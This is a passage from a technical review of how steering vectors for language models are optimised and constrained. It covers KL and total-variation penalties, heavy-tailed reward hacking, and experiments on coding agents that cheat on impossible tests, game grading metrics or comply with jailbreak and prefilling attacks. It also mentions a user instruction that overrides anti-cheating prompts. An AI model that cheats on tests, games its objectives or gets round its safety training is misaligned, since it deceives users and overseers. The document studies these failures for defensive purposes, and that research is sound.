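The lower limit has to fit the task, because code, quotations and standard refusals are predictable without being broken. A developer might therefore set the range from unsteered answers to the same prompts. Averaging over the whole output can still hide failures. For example, 150 tokens of looping text at 0.1 nats per token followed by 150 tokens of nonsense at 5 nats per token average 2.55, which could fall within the range. Applying the range to short windows catches this case.

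Another option is to add an entropy bonus η × H(p) to the score, where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the next-token distribution p and η is a small weight. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the bonus discourages the near-certain predictions that keep a loop going. But if η is too large, the optimiser can raise the score by flattening every next-token distribution, and the text becomes increasingly nonsensical. The bonus therefore needs an upper NLL limit as well. Neither the bonus nor the limit measures repetition directly, as counting repeated phrases does.

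### Fluent text without the intended behaviour

A larger problem is that a likelihood limit cannot separate answers that are equally probable under the unsteered model, even if it measures fluency perfectly. For example, a coding agent could honestly report that a test is impossible, or quietly cheat and describe the result in the same calm style, and the unsteered model may assign both answers the same probability.

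*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, states this as a formula. Let R be the score the optimiser sees and β the weight on a KL penalty (a measure of distance from the reference, defined below). Over all possible distributions, the best one gives each sample x the probability

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

where p_ref is the reference model. For two samples that are equally likely under the reference, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp((R₁ − R₂)/β), so the score alone decides. If the cheating answer scores 0.9, the honest one 0.7 and β is 0.1, cheating becomes e², or about 7.4 times, as likely as honesty. A heavier penalty shrinks this ratio towards 1 but never favours the honest answer.

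The limit can even reject a good output and accept a bad one, because some desirable behaviour is unusual for the unsteered model, which may be the reason for steering it. For example, if an honest refusal to submit has a mean NLL of 3.0 and a fluent false report has a mean NLL of 2.2, a limit of 2.6 rejects the refusal and accepts the false report.

### KL divergence and total variation

Comparing whole distributions gives more information than the probability of the tokens that happened to appear. For a steered distribution p and a reference q, the KL divergence of p from q is

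KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Swapping the two gives KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), usually a different number. KL(p‖q) grows large when steering adds probability to something the reference almost ruled out. KL(q‖p) grows large when steering removes something the reference used. Total variation is symmetric:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

Total variation distance equals the largest change in the probability of any event. Suppose the unsteered model gives three possible tokens the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). One steering vector moves 0.10 of probability from the first token to the second, and another moves the same amount from the first to the third.

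| Steered probabilities | TV | KL of steered from reference | KL of reference from steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| (0.80, 0.09, 0.11) | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.082 |

Total variation is the same for both changes, but KL penalises the second more, which made a rare token eleven times as likely. The larger penalty is useful if that token begins nonsense, but it works against the steering if the token begins the honest answer the developer wanted.

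The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a token's probability falls to zero. Moving the second token's probability to the first gives (0.99, 0, 0.01). The KL divergence of the steered distribution from the reference is then only 0.094, but that of the reference from the steered distribution is infinite. The first divergence can therefore stay small even when strong steering reduces variety.

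KL is also related to the two NLL checks described earlier, because the expected NLL of steered text under the unsteered model equals KL(p‖q) + H(p). KL is therefore this expected NLL minus the steered model's entropy. If the steered model always writes the 300-token loop above, its entropy is zero and its KL is the full 68 nats, while a model identical to the reference has a KL of zero whatever its NLL. The loop therefore looks safer than ordinary text when measured by NLL but worse when measured by KL. The protection is weaker if KL is measured per token, since the loop's KL is then only 0.23 nats. It almost disappears if the developer measures KL only after the loop has begun, since the unsteered model would continue the loop too.

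Pinsker's inequality connects the two distances:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation (TV) in terms of KL, and it holds for KL in either direction. A KL limit of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a TV of at most 0.10. A TV limit doesn't limit KL, which can be infinite even when TV is 0.10. If steering raises an event's probability from one in a billion to 10%, TV is still 0.10, while KL is about 1.75 nats. A TV limit therefore leaves rare events unprotected, so general theory can't support a claim that TV is safer than KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that limits on TV behave "much worse" than limits on KL, even when the reference is a perfect copy of someone trustworthy.

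TV has a practical advantage because it can't exceed 1, so a single rare token can't dominate the loss. Training may also be more stable with a particular TV limit than with a particular KL limit. Clark uses a TV barrier whose limit scales with entropy, and whether it delivers its claimed guarantees depends on that specific design. Any per-token limit also has to account for text length, because a TV of 0.01 at every token allows a TV of up to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95, between the distributions over 300-token texts.

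A steered model can stay close to the unsteered model and still behave badly. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a model trained to imitate trusted people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model gives it a 1% probability because it can't rule the action out, and the steered model does the same. The steered model's KL from the unsteered one is zero, and the people's KL from the unsteered model is only 0.01, but the steered model's KL from the people is infinite. They also prove, for an idealised learner, that a fairly small KL allowance can permit almost the maximum reward in situations unlike any in the training data, because a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour there.

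### The argument from heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can at least prevent a flawed score from running away. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of a text and X is the error. The answer depends on how often the unsteered model would produce texts with extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that

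e^(ax) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every a > 0

Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal and exponential distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any allowance ε, some policy (a rule that gives each next token a probability) has mean reward above M and KL divergence from the reference below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of texts scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Scale down all other texts to make room. The mean reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of texts now scores at least t. The main part of the KL is

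(c/t) × log((c/t)/P(U > t))

which is at most (c/t) × (−log P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so dividing by t sends the KL to zero. Suppose that c = 5, and compare a power law, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
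| 100 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 4.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 0.00014 | 5.00 |

In every row, the mean reward rises by at least about 5. The penalty nearly vanishes under the power law as the extreme texts become rarer and more extreme, but stays at about 5 nats under the exponential tail.

To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues assume that each generated token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Token-by-token probabilities can then reproduce the new distribution over texts exactly. They also assume that real value V is light-tailed, which means that mean V must return to its unsteered level as the KL goes to zero. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the real gain disappears. If the objective is U − β × KL, no choice of β prevents this. The theorem doesn't require the error to be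 independent of real value.

In the matching positive result, loosening the penalty eventually makes real value as large as desired, but this requires error and value to be independent and light-tailed, and value to have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues show that light tails alone don't ensure this, with an example that selects texts by a score threshold. In the example, real value V is normally distributed, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, yet nearly all texts with very high scores have V between −1 and 1, and their average real value is zero.

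The theorem proves that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but it doesn't imply that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. They also tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. Searching for token sequences that Starling scored highly produced extremely improbable text. Outputting the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by 13.35 nats. Such a search can miss better sequences, so this is moderate evidence about the two models and very little evidence about other scores.

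Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which weights large probability ratios more heavily:

D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ q (p/q)^α, with α > 1

In the power-law example above, D₂ rises from 7.8 nats at a threshold of 100 to 17.0 at a million, while KL falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the mean reward finite for a family of distributions that includes many with heavy tails, but not power laws. For α = 2, power laws with finite variance are also covered by a standard inequality, by which the gain in mean reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference times √(e^D₂ − 1). In their experiments, stronger Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the measured reward closer to the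 real one than KL did. They added heavy tails to some of the rewards because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. These results limit how far a score can inflate, but they don't rule out gamed answers with moderate scores.

### Which assumptions fit a steering vector

For steering, the most doubtful assumption is that the optimiser can choose any distribution over texts. The construction needs a model that behaves almost normally but produces an extreme text once in thousands of answers. A steering vector adds the same few thousand numbers to the activations for every prompt, and at high strength it overwhelms the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed. It therefore seems poorly suited to such a selective change. But later layers respond to the vector differently in different contexts, so such a change remains possible, and a steering adapter is more flexible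 than a vector.

Many steering scores also have a maximum. A judge's rating stops at 100, and a loss based on the probability of a chosen sentence can't fall below zero, so neither can provide the unbounded rewards the theorem requires. A score that measures how far raw activations have moved along a direction has no such maximum unless the developer caps the vector's length. Strictly, every score on texts of limited length is bounded, but Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

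The reward may not depend on generated text either. Meek and colleagues optimised the probability of prepared sentences, and Clark's objective uses internal activations. The theorem does not directly apply in such cases, because there is no distribution of rewards over generated texts. The KL may also differ from the one in the theorem. KL measured on fixed texts can miss changes in text that only the steered model would write. If the developer uses the KL of the reference model from the steered model, raising the probability of rare texts to c/t adds only about c/t nats, which goes to zero as t grows, even with light tails.

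These mismatches weaken the theorem as a prediction about steering vectors, but a likelihood limit is still not sufficient. A vector can game the objective even if scores are bounded and have no heavy tail. Suppose the unsteered model already writes fluent, dishonest answers 2% of the time, and these answers get the maximum steering score. A vector that makes the model write only such answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the unsteered model of log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats for the whole answer. Over 300 tokens, that is 0.013 nats per token.

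## Experiments with objectives that stop at a target likelihood

Gradient descent keeps lowering the loss for as long as it can, even after the steering vector has the intended effect. One way to limit this over-optimisation is to stop when the loss reaches a chosen target. The loss measures how probable the steered model finds a fixed text that the researcher chose before training, whereas the likelihood limits in the previous section measure how probable the steered model's own text is under the unsteered model. Stopping at a target loss takes no extra computation because the optimiser already calculates the loss at every step.

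### Training a vector on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan's method needs only one prompt and a target text for the model to write or avoid in reply. Promotion steering uses the loss L⁺ given earlier, and suppression steering uses L⁻. A vector has several thousand adjustable numbers, so it could fit one short text and affect nothing else. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky reports that the vectors often carry over to other prompts. For the model trained to pick harmful actions when unobserved, the best vector reversed most of the choices it was meant to reverse and few of the others. Subtracting it changed 1.1% of choices already benign, and adding it changed 15.9% of those already harmful. But the model could only answer A or B, so these figures can't show whether the vector damages longer text.

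*But what is your honest answer?* (2025) uses the method to give judge models an honest alternative to compare with a suspect answer. It trains each vector on a 50-token response, following settings that Dunefsky and Cohan suggested. Training runs for up to 30 steps, stopping early if the loss falls below 3.

How strict a target loss of 3 is depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. If it is summed over the 50 tokens, as in the formula for L⁺, the whole response must reach a probability of e⁻³, or 5%, which requires about 94% per token. If the loss is averaged, 5% per token is enough, and the whole response can remain very unlikely. A target may therefore be far too strict or too loose if it is copied from another project without checking how the loss was calculated, or applied to a text of a different length.

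A target also has no effect until the optimiser reaches it, so if the text is too unlikely for any reasonable vector to produce, the optimiser may keep lengthening the vector. Most projects therefore limit the vector's length too. *PIVOT* (2026), which steers a model towards particular teaching moves when it acts as a tutor, uses both a length penalty and a hard maximum. These limits apply only during training, so a developer can still multiply the finished vector by too much. As in the strength sweeps, the tutor made the intended move most often at moderate strengths, and relevance and fluency dropped sharply at high ones.

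Another option is to restrict where the vector can go. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), which adapts the method to models that read images, adds a penalty to the suppression loss:

L⁻ + γ × Dis(v, E)

Here E is a reference point that the paper calls a generative anchor, Dis measures how far the vector is from it, and γ keeps the penalty from overwhelming the main loss. The penalty is meant to compensate for training on a single example, which may not lead the optimiser to a good solution in a limited number of steps.

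### Why suppression needs a floor

A developer who wants a text to become less likely might simply minimise its log-probability. The suppression loss −log(1 − p) behaves very differently once the text is already rare:

| Probability of the unwanted token | log p | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.00010 |
| 0.00000001 | −18.42 | 0.00000001 |

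Log p has no minimum, so an optimiser minimising it can go on distorting the model indefinitely. Each hundredfold drop in probability lowers the loss by another 4.6, even a drop from one in ten thousand to one in a million, which no user would notice. The suppression loss cannot fall below zero and is already close to zero at a probability of 0.01, so the optimiser has almost nothing to gain by lowering the probability further.

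A suppression objective still doesn't specify what the model should write instead. As Dunefsky points out, it maximises the probability of everything except the target text, and nearly all of that is nonsense. Suppose that a model gave equal probability to all of its 150,000 possible tokens. Each token of the unwanted sentence would have a probability of 1 in 150,000, and the loss for a 20-token sentence would be about 0.0001. That is close to the best possible loss, even though the model would be producing random noise.

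The loss also penalises the wrong tokens most. Suppose the unwanted sentence begins "I'll hard-code", and the model gives "hard" a probability of 0.1 and then follows "hard-" with "code" 99% of the time. The first of these tokens determines whether the model cheats, but it adds only 0.1 nats to the loss. The second adds 4.6 nats, over forty times as much, although it only finishes a word. To get the loss to zero, an optimiser must make the model bad at finishing words and phrases, which is hard to do in one sentence without also doing it in others.

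The flatness of the loss near zero gives limited protection because Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient can still produce a step of ordinary size. A target loss stops the optimisation once the loss reaches it. Mixed steering also helps, because probability removed from the suppressed text can move to the sensible text being promoted.

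### A target taken from the unsteered model

In a follow-up post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky gets the target from the model itself. He first measures the log-probability that the unsteered model gives to the chosen text y when a prompt x′ explicitly asks for that kind of text. He then trains the vector on a prompt x that doesn't ask for it, with the loss

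(log p_v(y | x) − c × log p(y | x′))²

where p_v is the steered model's probability and c is a fixed fraction, 0.75 in these experiments. If the text has a log-probability of −20 when the prompt asks for it, the target is −15, or about one in 3 million. That sounds tiny, but any exact passage of code is improbable, because there are so many other ways to write code that does the same thing.

Because the difference is squared, the loss rises again if the text becomes too likely. At a log-probability of −5, the example above would have a loss of 100, the same as at −25. Dunefsky calls this satisficing, which means seeking a good enough result instead of the maximum. The hope is that the vector will capture the general behaviour without fixing on one exact string. He arrived at the procedure by trying different settings and gives no figures comparing it with plain maximisation, so the benefit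 of the target is plausible but untested.

Dunefsky trained the vectors on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and had a Llama model rate answers to unrelated open-ended questions. The steered model gave more low-coherence answers than the unsteered one, and coherence fell further as he raised the strength of one vector.

The content of the answers also changed with steering strength. At moderate strengths the model's answers reflected a general disposition, but at high strengths it began to write code and talk about hacking when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Dunefsky guesses that a strong enough vector replaces the context instead of blending with it. The evidence for this shift in content is limited to word counts for one vector and one question. If the shift is real, increasing the strength can bring back the narrow fixation that satisficing is supposed to avoid, because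 the target likelihood applied only at the strength used in training.

### A base model's surprisal as a test for abnormal text

A target loss doesn't measure whether the steered model writes normally on other prompts. To measure that, Dunefsky and Cohan used the base-model test described earlier, in which consistently false answers scored as far more abnormal than answers that switched without warning from falsehood to truth. They gave the base model a context of truthful answers from the unsteered model, then measured the mean surprisal per token of each steered answer as a continuation of that context. This is closely related to data compression, since an answer with low surprisal would take few bits to store, given the base model and the context.

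Promotion steering at layers 11 and 13 gave even lower surprisal than the abrupt switches, and lower than a contrastive vector. Dunefsky at first thought the switches meant that the optimiser had failed to find the right direction. He concluded from the surprisal scores that going back to the facts is the more normal behaviour, and that the model could already do it before it was trained to follow instructions.

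To see how this ranking can arise, suppose that each answer has 40 tokens and that the loss is 1 nat on an ordinary token and 6 nats on an unexpected one. A truthful answer with no unexpected tokens has an average loss of 1.0 nats per token. An answer that contradicts itself once, with two unexpected tokens at the switch, averages (2 × 6 + 38 × 1)/40 = 1.25. A consistent false biography needs invented details throughout, so it has more unexpected tokens. With ten of them, it averages (10 × 6 + 30 × 1)/40 = 2.25.

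A likelihood gate set at 1.5 nats would reject the consistent story and accept the self-contradictory answer, which calls Einstein a musician and then credits him with relativity. The gate would therefore work poorly both for steering a model to write fiction or stay in character and for getting truthful answers. Setting the limit on the least likely token wouldn't separate the two answers, since both contain tokens at 6 nats.

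The context probably matters too. Dunefsky and Cohan put truthful answers in front of the base model, which presumably made further truthful answers more predictable. A context of short stories might reverse the ranking. A gate therefore needs a reference context that matches what the steered model is supposed to write. Even then, it measures typicality, which can differ from both truth and consistency. These vectors were also trained without using surprisal. An optimiser that had to keep surprisal low could find strange text that scores well, so the test might be less reliable in an objective than it was as an evaluation.

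*But what is your honest answer?* also measures surprisal, but under the steered model. It looks for the layer where a vector makes ordinary responses likely and responses to a manipulation-provoking prompt unlikely. Steering at layers 8 to 13 kept the surprisal of ordinary responses below 1 nat per token. This measures whether the vector met its training objective, but it can't replace a test by a model that isn't being steered.

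### Stopping each completion separately

Meek and colleagues extended the method from one example to many to try to stop a coding agent from cheating. They used Qwen3.5-27B and 103 transcripts of the agent facing impossible tests. Of the 42 transcripts that ended in cheating, they used 24 for training and 8 for choosing settings. The 108 cheating sentences described earlier came from 13 of the training transcripts, after a second round of judging removed sentences in which the agent only considered cheating.

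Whole transcripts were too long for training, at about 80,000 tokens, so each prompt contained only the latest user message and the agent's reasoning in the current turn, up to the cheating sentence. The six promoted completions were short statements such as "I should not hack the tests", followed by a resolution to submit an honest attempt.

With many examples, a target on the total loss can mislead. Suppose that ten completions have a combined target of 50 nats. The optimiser could meet it with nine completions at 1 nat and one at 41, having pushed nine too hard and left one almost untouched. Meek and colleagues therefore gave every completion its own target λ and minimised

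J(v) = Σ max(0, L⁻ − λ)² + Σ max(0, L⁺ − λ)²

over the suppressed and promoted completions. This is the squared hinge from the previous section, except that here it makes up the whole objective instead of restraining some other score. A completion at 25 nats pulls on the vector twenty times as hard as one at 6 nats when λ is 5.

The target loss for every completion was 5 nats, summed over its tokens. Spread evenly over a 20-token sentence, that is 0.25 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 78% for each token of a promoted sentence and about 22% for each token of a suppressed one. A suppressed sentence can also meet the target if one highly predictable token, such as the "code" in "hard-code", stays at 99% and the others are improbable.

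The promoted sentences show more clearly what can happen without a target. The six sentences share the same probability, since the model can only write one of them at a given point. Their average NLL can't go below log 6, or 1.79 nats, and it reaches that minimum only if the model writes one of the six every time. An optimiser with no stopping point would therefore push the agent towards saying nothing except these statements of its good intentions. At 5 nats each, the six sentences together take up only 4% of the probability, leaving 96% for anything else the model might write.

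Meek and colleagues trained one vector for addition and another for capping, which moves an activation only when its component along the vector passes a threshold. They trained each vector through the same operation they later used for steering, at layer 35. They tested on 30 tasks, with two runs per setting.

| Setting | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
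| Unsteered | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Addition, strength 12 | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| Addition, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Addition, strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| Capping at −4 | 3% | 83% | 70% |
| Capping at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Capping at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |

Addition did not clearly reduce task success. Capping may have reduced it, since the success rate was 5 to 12 points below the unsteered rate at all three thresholds, though the 90% confidence intervals overlap. The result for addition is impressive because training used only single turns, while the test runs lasted up to 120. But a prompt listing principles against cheating achieved most of the same improvement without steering, with 2% cheating, 78% honest submissions and a 77% success rate. The case for steering rests mainly on robustness, since a one-sentence instruction in the user's message to disregard such rules undid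 most of the prompt's effect. Meek and colleagues don't report how the steered agent responds to the same instruction.

The coding results don't include a rate of degenerate output. The researchers measured that rate on 309 requests for writing or code from the School of Reward Hacks dataset. Each request includes a grading metric that the model can exploit, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords. The researchers trained additional vectors to promote sentences that reject hacking without mentioning submission, because these requests involve nothing to submit. The judge counted an answer as degenerate if it was empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

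| Setting | Gamed the metric | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Original vector, addition at 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| New vector, addition at 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| New vector, addition at 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| New vector, capping at −15 | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| New vector, capping at −25 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| Difference of averages, addition at −24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |

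Going from 24 to 28 halved the rate of gaming, but almost entirely because more answers broke. Degenerate answers rose by five points, and honest and complete ones by one. The difference of averages, which involves no optimisation, left more gaming but almost never broke the text. The promoted sentences also made a large difference. The original vector, trained on sentences about submitting, gave more degenerate answers at 20 than the new one did at 24, and nearly twice as much gaming.

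Meek and colleagues write that stopping on individual examples keeps some of them from being optimised into incoherence. The argument makes sense, but the experiment doesn't test it, because they report no runs with a different target or no target. They also limited training to 25 steps and cut the additive vector back to length 24 whenever it grew longer.

The length limit may have mattered more than the target. Adam's first step changes every number in the vector by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.3. For a vector of 5,000 numbers, typical for a model of this size, that step has a length of about 0.3 × √5000, or 21. The vector probably hit the limit within a few steps, whatever the target was. The researchers also rescaled the finished vector to the strengths in the tables, so a completion that met its target in training may be well above or below it in use. Nobody seems to have trained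 several vectors at targets of, say, 1, 5 and 20 nats and compared their rates of degenerate output at equal strength, which would show how much the target contributes.

### Vectors that convince an activation oracle

These objectives all involve the steered model's own output probabilities. *Dreaming Vectors* instead takes its objective from an activation oracle, a different language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The post's author wanted to know whether a vector that makes the oracle report that a concept is present would also change the steered model's behaviour. The steered model was Gemma 2 9B, and the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of it.

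The author fed a vector to the oracle as if it were an activation, asked a question such as what group of animals the model was thinking about, and used gradient descent to make the oracle answer with a chosen word. The loss was

L = max(0, L_oracle − 0.01) + 5 × (‖v‖ − 1)²

where L_oracle is the NLL of the chosen word and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. The margin of 0.01 nats means that the optimiser stops pushing once the oracle gives the word a probability of 99%. The other term keeps the vector's length near 1, but only for numerical stability. It doesn't limit the steering at all, since the author rescaled every finished vector to length 1 and multiplied it by 300 before adding it at layer 21.

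Some vectors changed the model's behaviour strikingly. When asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin, but with the bird vector it listed five birds. Other vectors worked only some of the time or had the reverse effect. The vector for a male user produced a list of men's wedding clothes only when the author subtracted it. One attempt at the same concept also made the model answer in Dutch, which nothing in the objective ruled out. Vectors for "owl" and "business" had almost no effect. The author's rough impression, not based on a count, is that about 40% of examples showed a visible effect. Some of the failures were incoherent text.

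A vector could meet a very strict target and still fail to steer. The author searched for such failures by adding a third term to the loss, the mean squared difference between the steered and unsteered model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. Of the vectors that the oracle accepted, the author kept the one that changed these activations least.

For birds, the difference fell from 52 to 1.5 while the oracle's confidence stayed the same. Steered with this vector at 300, the model named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At 1,000 it kept repeating a phrase about common domesticated animals, still with no birds. The result held up in three attempts, but birds were the only concept for which it was reliable. However, the oracle receives the vector at its first layer, while the steering happens at layer 21, so the vector may mean something different in each place. The author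 thinks this is unlikely to explain the results but didn't test it.

The bird vector is a clear case of gaming the objective, and the optimisation selected it because of the added term. That term penalises departure from the unsteered model, much like the penalties developers use to keep steered text fluent. When the objective doesn't depend on what the model writes, the vector that best satisfies both terms can leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

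## Experiments that penalise departure from the unsteered model

The bird vector satisfied a penalty for changing the model's activations, but it also had no effect on what the model wrote. A more useful design pairs the penalty with a term for the wanted behaviour and applies the two terms to different prompts:

loss = (target loss on prompts A) + λ × (distance from the unsteered model on prompts B)

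Steering should change the model's behaviour on the prompts in set A but not on those in set B. The distance is usually the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities, or the squared distance between their activations. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two terms.

The choice of set B determines what the penalty protects. If B contains only ordinary questions, such as ones about cooking and homework, a vector can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests without increasing the penalty. If B contains only harmful requests, the penalty protects the refusals but not the answers to ordinary questions. The first two methods below use these opposite choices of B.

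### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, trained the model to cope with the unfamiliar activations that strong steering produces, instead of optimising the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, minimises

average over v of KL(p_v(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x))

where p_v is the model in training with a steering vector v added, p₀ is the original model without steering, and x is a benign prompt from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. At each step the researchers pick a concept such as crime or anger, compute a vector from a few sentences about it and a few about something harmless such as tennis, and multiply it by a random strength. They then adjust a small trained change to the model's weights so that its predictions move back towards those of the original. In 12.5% of batches they add no vector, which helps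 the model keep its ordinary abilities. The training used 200,000 examples and took about 12 hours on one GPU.

This loss has no target term, so taken to its limit, it would produce a model that ignores every steering vector on every prompt. To avoid this, Stickland and colleagues rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, being very unlike UltraChat conversations. Tolerance learned on the conversations might therefore not carry over to jailbreaks.

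The researchers then steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusal, using a vector computed from good and bad replies to harmful requests. In this experiment, negative strengths steer towards refusal. They measured how often two kinds of attack succeeded. One used jailbreak prompts, and the other (prefilling) began the model's answer with the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores free-text answers to 80 benign questions.

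| Model | Strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL training | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

Steering at −0.5 lowered the original model's helpfulness by 0.48 points and the trained model's by only 0.20. At −0.75, the drops were 1.86 and 1.46, so proportionally most of the protection was gone. The two models resisted both attacks equally well at −0.75, which is good evidence that the training had not simply taught the model to ignore steering.

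The same trained model also did better when steered with a sycophancy vector. Stickland and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer. At a strength of −1, the original model picked the user's suggestion 41% of the time and the correct answer 37% of the time. The trained model picked the suggestion 35% of the time and the correct answer 41%, and it scored 6.61 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.45 for the original. The KL training had used vectors for concepts like crime, so the model's tolerance of steering wasn't specific to one vector.

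However, the effect on safety was small. According to the paper's summary, its best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks. That method adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the main results, the combination reduced jailbreak success by a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%. DPO and the same steering without KL training reached 13.4%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.17 instead of 6.30. In that comparison, KL training therefore slightly improved helpfulness but did not increase resistance to jailbreaks.

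Another weakness of the jailbreak figures is that the researchers told the judge model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to count nonsensical output as containing no problematic content. A steered model that answers a jailbreak with gibberish therefore gets a perfect safety score. MT-Bench would reveal broken text on benign prompts, but the penalty keeps the model close to its unsteered behaviour on those prompts. The researchers don't report coherence on jailbreaks, where the penalty doesn't apply. At −0.75, where even the benign answers had become much worse, some of the apparent safety could be degenerate output.

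The study tests the penalty fairly well because it compares models with and without KL training at equal steering strengths and evaluates free text. It doesn't include a model trained on the same conversations for the same time by another method, although in initial experiments the KL loss worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's outputs.

### Changing a vector to preserve refusals

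*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) re-optimises the steering vector without changing the model's weights. It starts from contrastive vectors for two traits, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and survival instinct. As a side effect, steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the corrigibility vector raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%, although the examples used to build the vector did not concern harmful requests.

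The researchers look for a replacement v for the original vector v_A by minimising

‖z(x_A; v) − z(x_A; v_A)‖² + λ‖z(x_B; v) − z(x_B; 0)‖²

where z is the activation at the last token of the prompt, a few layers after the steering. On benign prompts x_A, the new vector should have the same effect as the old one. On harmful prompts x_B, it should have no effect. Each set contains only 32 prompts.

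An optimiser could reduce the second term by shrinking the vector, which would also weaken the wanted behaviour. Aravindan and colleagues prevent this by restoring the vector to its original length after every step. This is one of the few explicit guards against gaming the objective in these studies, but the optimiser could still turn the vector towards a direction that has little effect on later layers, as happened with the bird vector. Only the first term discourages that.

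The experiment also contains a cleaner test of the penalty than it first appears to. The search starts at v_A, where the first term is exactly zero and can't improve. With λ = 0, the optimiser would therefore leave the vector unchanged, so the comparison with the original vector shows the effect of adding the second term. With λ = 15, the results for corrigibility in Qwen depended on the layer at which the researchers compared activations:

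| Vector | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7% |
| Original | 45.0% |
| Re-optimised, compared at layer 22 | 28.4% |
| Re-optimised, compared at layer 24 | 26.6% |
| Re-optimised, compared at layer 26 | 32.2% |
| Re-optimised, compared at the final layer | 34.1% |

Every version removed more than half of the side effect. The paper's claim that compliance fell below the unsteered level holds only for the better settings, and for Qwen the margin is within the noise of a test with 320 requests. Raising λ from 10 to 25 at the final layer didn't lower compliance, which went from 33.1% to 34.7%. If squared distance between activations were a good measure of lost refusals, giving it more weight should have brought compliance closer to 28.7%.

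The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct look better but are harder to explain. Its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 25.6% without steering to 16.9% with the best re-optimised corrigibility vector. A penalty that matched the unsteered model perfectly would have kept it at 25.6%, so the vector evidently still changed the model's behaviour on these prompts, and the change happened to be one the researchers wanted. They report no fluency score, so it isn't clear whether the additional non-compliant responses were proper refusals or poor text. They measure the wanted traits by the probability of answers to 80 multiple-choice questions per trait, which doesn't show the quality of the text the model generates.

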